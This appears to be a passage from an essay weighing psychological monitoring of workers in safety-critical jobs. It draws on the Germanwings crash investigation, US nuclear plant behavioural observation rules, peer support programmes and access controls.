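Psychological monitoring is hardest to dismiss in jobs where one person can kill many others. On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, then set the aircraft to descend into the French Alps. He kept the door locked, and all 150 people on board died.

The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, sets out who knew that Lubitz was ill. He had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009. The medical centre of Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, knew this, and from then on his medical certificate stated that it would become invalid if the depression returned. New symptoms appeared in December 2014, about five months after his last examination. He saw several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them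 diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

None of Lubitz's doctors told the airline or the authorities, although some knew he was a pilot, according to a BEA official quoted in Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). German doctors can face up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality. The law allows them to break it to avert an imminent danger, but BEA found no clear guidance on when that applied. BEA's medical history mentions six periods of sick leave in the four months before the crash. Lubitz did not send Germanwings three of the certificates, including one covering the day of the crash.

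Workplace telemetry probably would not have filled this gap. His instructors rated him above standard, and none of the interviewed pilots who had recently flown with him had been concerned about his behaviour. Gulf Times' *Doctor urged psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash* reports that prosecutors found he had researched suicide methods, but the airline could have seen those searches only if he had made them on a system it monitored. The airline knew about some short absences, but these are common among healthy people too.

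However, the aircraft recorded that on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, someone repeatedly changed the selected altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible setting. The autopilot mode kept the aircraft on its normal path, and French controllers' screens did not yet display the setting. The fatal descent began about two hours later.

An automatic alert might have reached someone in that time. It would have flagged a dangerous setting, so nobody would have needed to guess the pilot's state of mind. But this idea comes from hindsight, and an airline would first have to find out how often pilots pass through such settings harmlessly.

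### Whether rare disasters justify many false flags

The base-rate problem alone does not settle this case. Suppose a group of airlines with 10,000 pilots uses a system that wrongly flags 1,000 of them a year and prevents one crash like this every century. If each false flag grounds a pilot for a week, pilots would lose 100,000 weeks over the century, or about 1,900 years. That is about 13 years for each of the 150 lives saved. A regulator might well accept that, even though only one flag in 100,000 would have prevented a crash.

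These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the system works and pilots do not react to it. No study described here has shown that software can identify a pilot who will do this. If the threat of being grounded led even a few more pilots to hide an illness and go untreated, as many already say they do, the system could cause a crash as well as prevent one. A low predictive value might be acceptable for these jobs, but only if the signal is valid.

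### How US nuclear plants use human observers

Nuclear plants have long used a different approach. The federal rule *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR) requires a psychological assessment before anyone may enter protected areas without an escort. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist conducts it using a standardised test. People with worrying scores and everyone in the jobs most critical to safety and security must also have a clinical interview.

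After that, the people covered by the rule observe one another. They pass an exam on what to look for, repeat the training or exam about once a year, and must report behaviour that could endanger the plant or the public. An official then reassesses the reported person's access and must withdraw it during the investigation if there is reason to doubt that the person is trustworthy or reliable. *Access Authorization*, a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the aim of the observation as noticing changes that could indicate impaired performance.

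Everyone this system covers knows about it, unlike a hidden score. Observers see behaviour in context and can ask about it. *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the regulator (NRC) in 2014, recommends a clear purpose, repeated observations over time, protection for people who report concerns, and independent checks on the programme. It also warns that high staff turnover makes it harder to learn what is normal for each person. Software has the same problem with new employees.

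Human observation has its own dangers. A related rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Behavioral observation*, requires staff to report risky behaviour both on and off site, including information about a colleague's character or reputation, which could easily lead to reports based on gossip. The laboratory based its recommendations on a review of research and a comparison of programmes, which does not establish that observation prevents accidents or sabotage. The rules may also change, because NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes revising access authorisation and fitness-for-duty requirements to reduce the burden on operators.

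Observation might not have stopped Lubitz either. BEA points out that pilots may fly together only a few times, which makes small changes hard to notice. At the French energy company EDF, doctors told BEA they were confident they would find out about unfit nuclear staff, because teams are small and people feel free to report illness. EDF moves unfit employees to other jobs at the same pay. The doctors could be wrong, but the policy removes one strong reason to hide illness.

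Lubitz had no such protection. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, and he had no cover for lost future income. Guaranteed pay might have made it easier for him to admit that he was ill, but it would not have replaced a career he had worked for. His illness may also have impaired his judgement.

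### What safety-critical employers can defend

A pilot cannot refuse a medical assessment and keep flying, because the danger to passengers outweighs the fifth test. That justification applies only to jobs in which one person's impairment could seriously endanger others. For those jobs, an employer can defend using trained observers, alerts about dangerous use of equipment, and assessments that clinicians conduct openly. Doctors should also have clear rules on when they may warn an authority about an imminent danger. The rules need to be narrow, because a general duty to report every depressed pilot would keep pilots from seeing doctors.

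An employer cannot yet defend using software that scores pilots' or reactor operators' messages for hidden illness, because the software fails the second test. The decision would be much closer if researchers validated such software on people in these jobs. Even then, clinicians would have to hold the results, and a flag should lead to a prompt assessment on full pay.

Monitoring people with security clearances needs a separate judgement, because millions of people hold clearances and most could not cause anything like a plane crash. Lang accepts that a few conditions, such as untreated psychosis, can impair the judgement that secret work requires, but adds that treatment can often reduce the risk. This supports assessing individuals when their conduct raises a concern, but not continuously scoring everyone with a clearance.

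### Care, management and limits on access

The fourth test requires comparing monitoring with other ways to reach the same goal. Confidential care is the obvious alternative for employees in distress, but BEA reports that airline staff sometimes avoid assistance programmes because they doubt the confidentiality, fear stigma or do not know the programmes exist. Employers can address all three problems without monitoring anyone, for example by using an outside provider that never names its clients.

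Rules that let people work while they are being treated can help too. BEA describes a study of 481 Australian holders of aviation medical certificates who had been prescribed antidepressants. They had 18 accidents, compared with 15 in a matched group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests a blanket ban may not be necessary.

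Peer support lets employees talk first to someone who knows the job. Each year, about 300 to 400 pilots at German airlines used one such programme, run by the Mayday Foundation. It was available to Lubitz, but investigators found no record that he had sought its help. BEA could not obtain precise data on how well these programmes work, so an employer should not treat them as proven. In *The MIROR Journal*, Call (2023), a deputy director of the US Defense Department's insider-threat programme, urges staff to act when someone close to them changes, because people often struggle in silence. Colleagues are more likely to act if they expect the person to be helped rather than punished.

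Better management may make the monitoring unnecessary. Shaw installed his own software at a small financial firm that had placed well-trained human resources staff in each work unit. Over a year, the software identified no situation that these staff did not already know about. Shaw and the firm agreed that it did not need routine monitoring, though the firm kept the software for individual investigations. This is only one firm, but the evidence is more credible because Shaw had good reason to hope his software would prove useful.

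Shaw considers the firm an exception because few companies can afford so many human resources staff. Yet a company without them would also struggle to respond well to the software's flags. He himself asks why an organisation should identify troubled employees if it cannot help them.

Overwork can also cause the security problems that monitoring is meant to catch. Lang cites a survey in which 59 percent of burned-out employees followed security rules, compared with 80 percent of others, though it does not prove that burnout caused the difference. In *Insider Risk Programs Are Mostly About Monitoring, Not Culture*, Trent (2026) argues that most incidents are mistakes and shortcuts, and that security teams buy monitoring tools partly because confronting managers about workloads is harder. He gives no data of his own, but an employer can check the idea by comparing security incidents with overtime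 in each team.

Limits on access are the best alternative when the main fear is damage. A company can require two people to approve a mass deletion, keep backups that no single administrator can erase, and remove employees' access to files they no longer need. These measures protect against saboteurs, careless employees, and outsiders with stolen passwords, and they do not require the company to single anyone out as unstable.

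Such limits can fail or create new risks. A cockpit door reinforced against hijackers kept the Germanwings captain from getting back in. After the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended having at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make a suicide more difficult but not impossible, since some earlier cases had happened with two pilots present. It also warned that bringing in another person could create a security risk.
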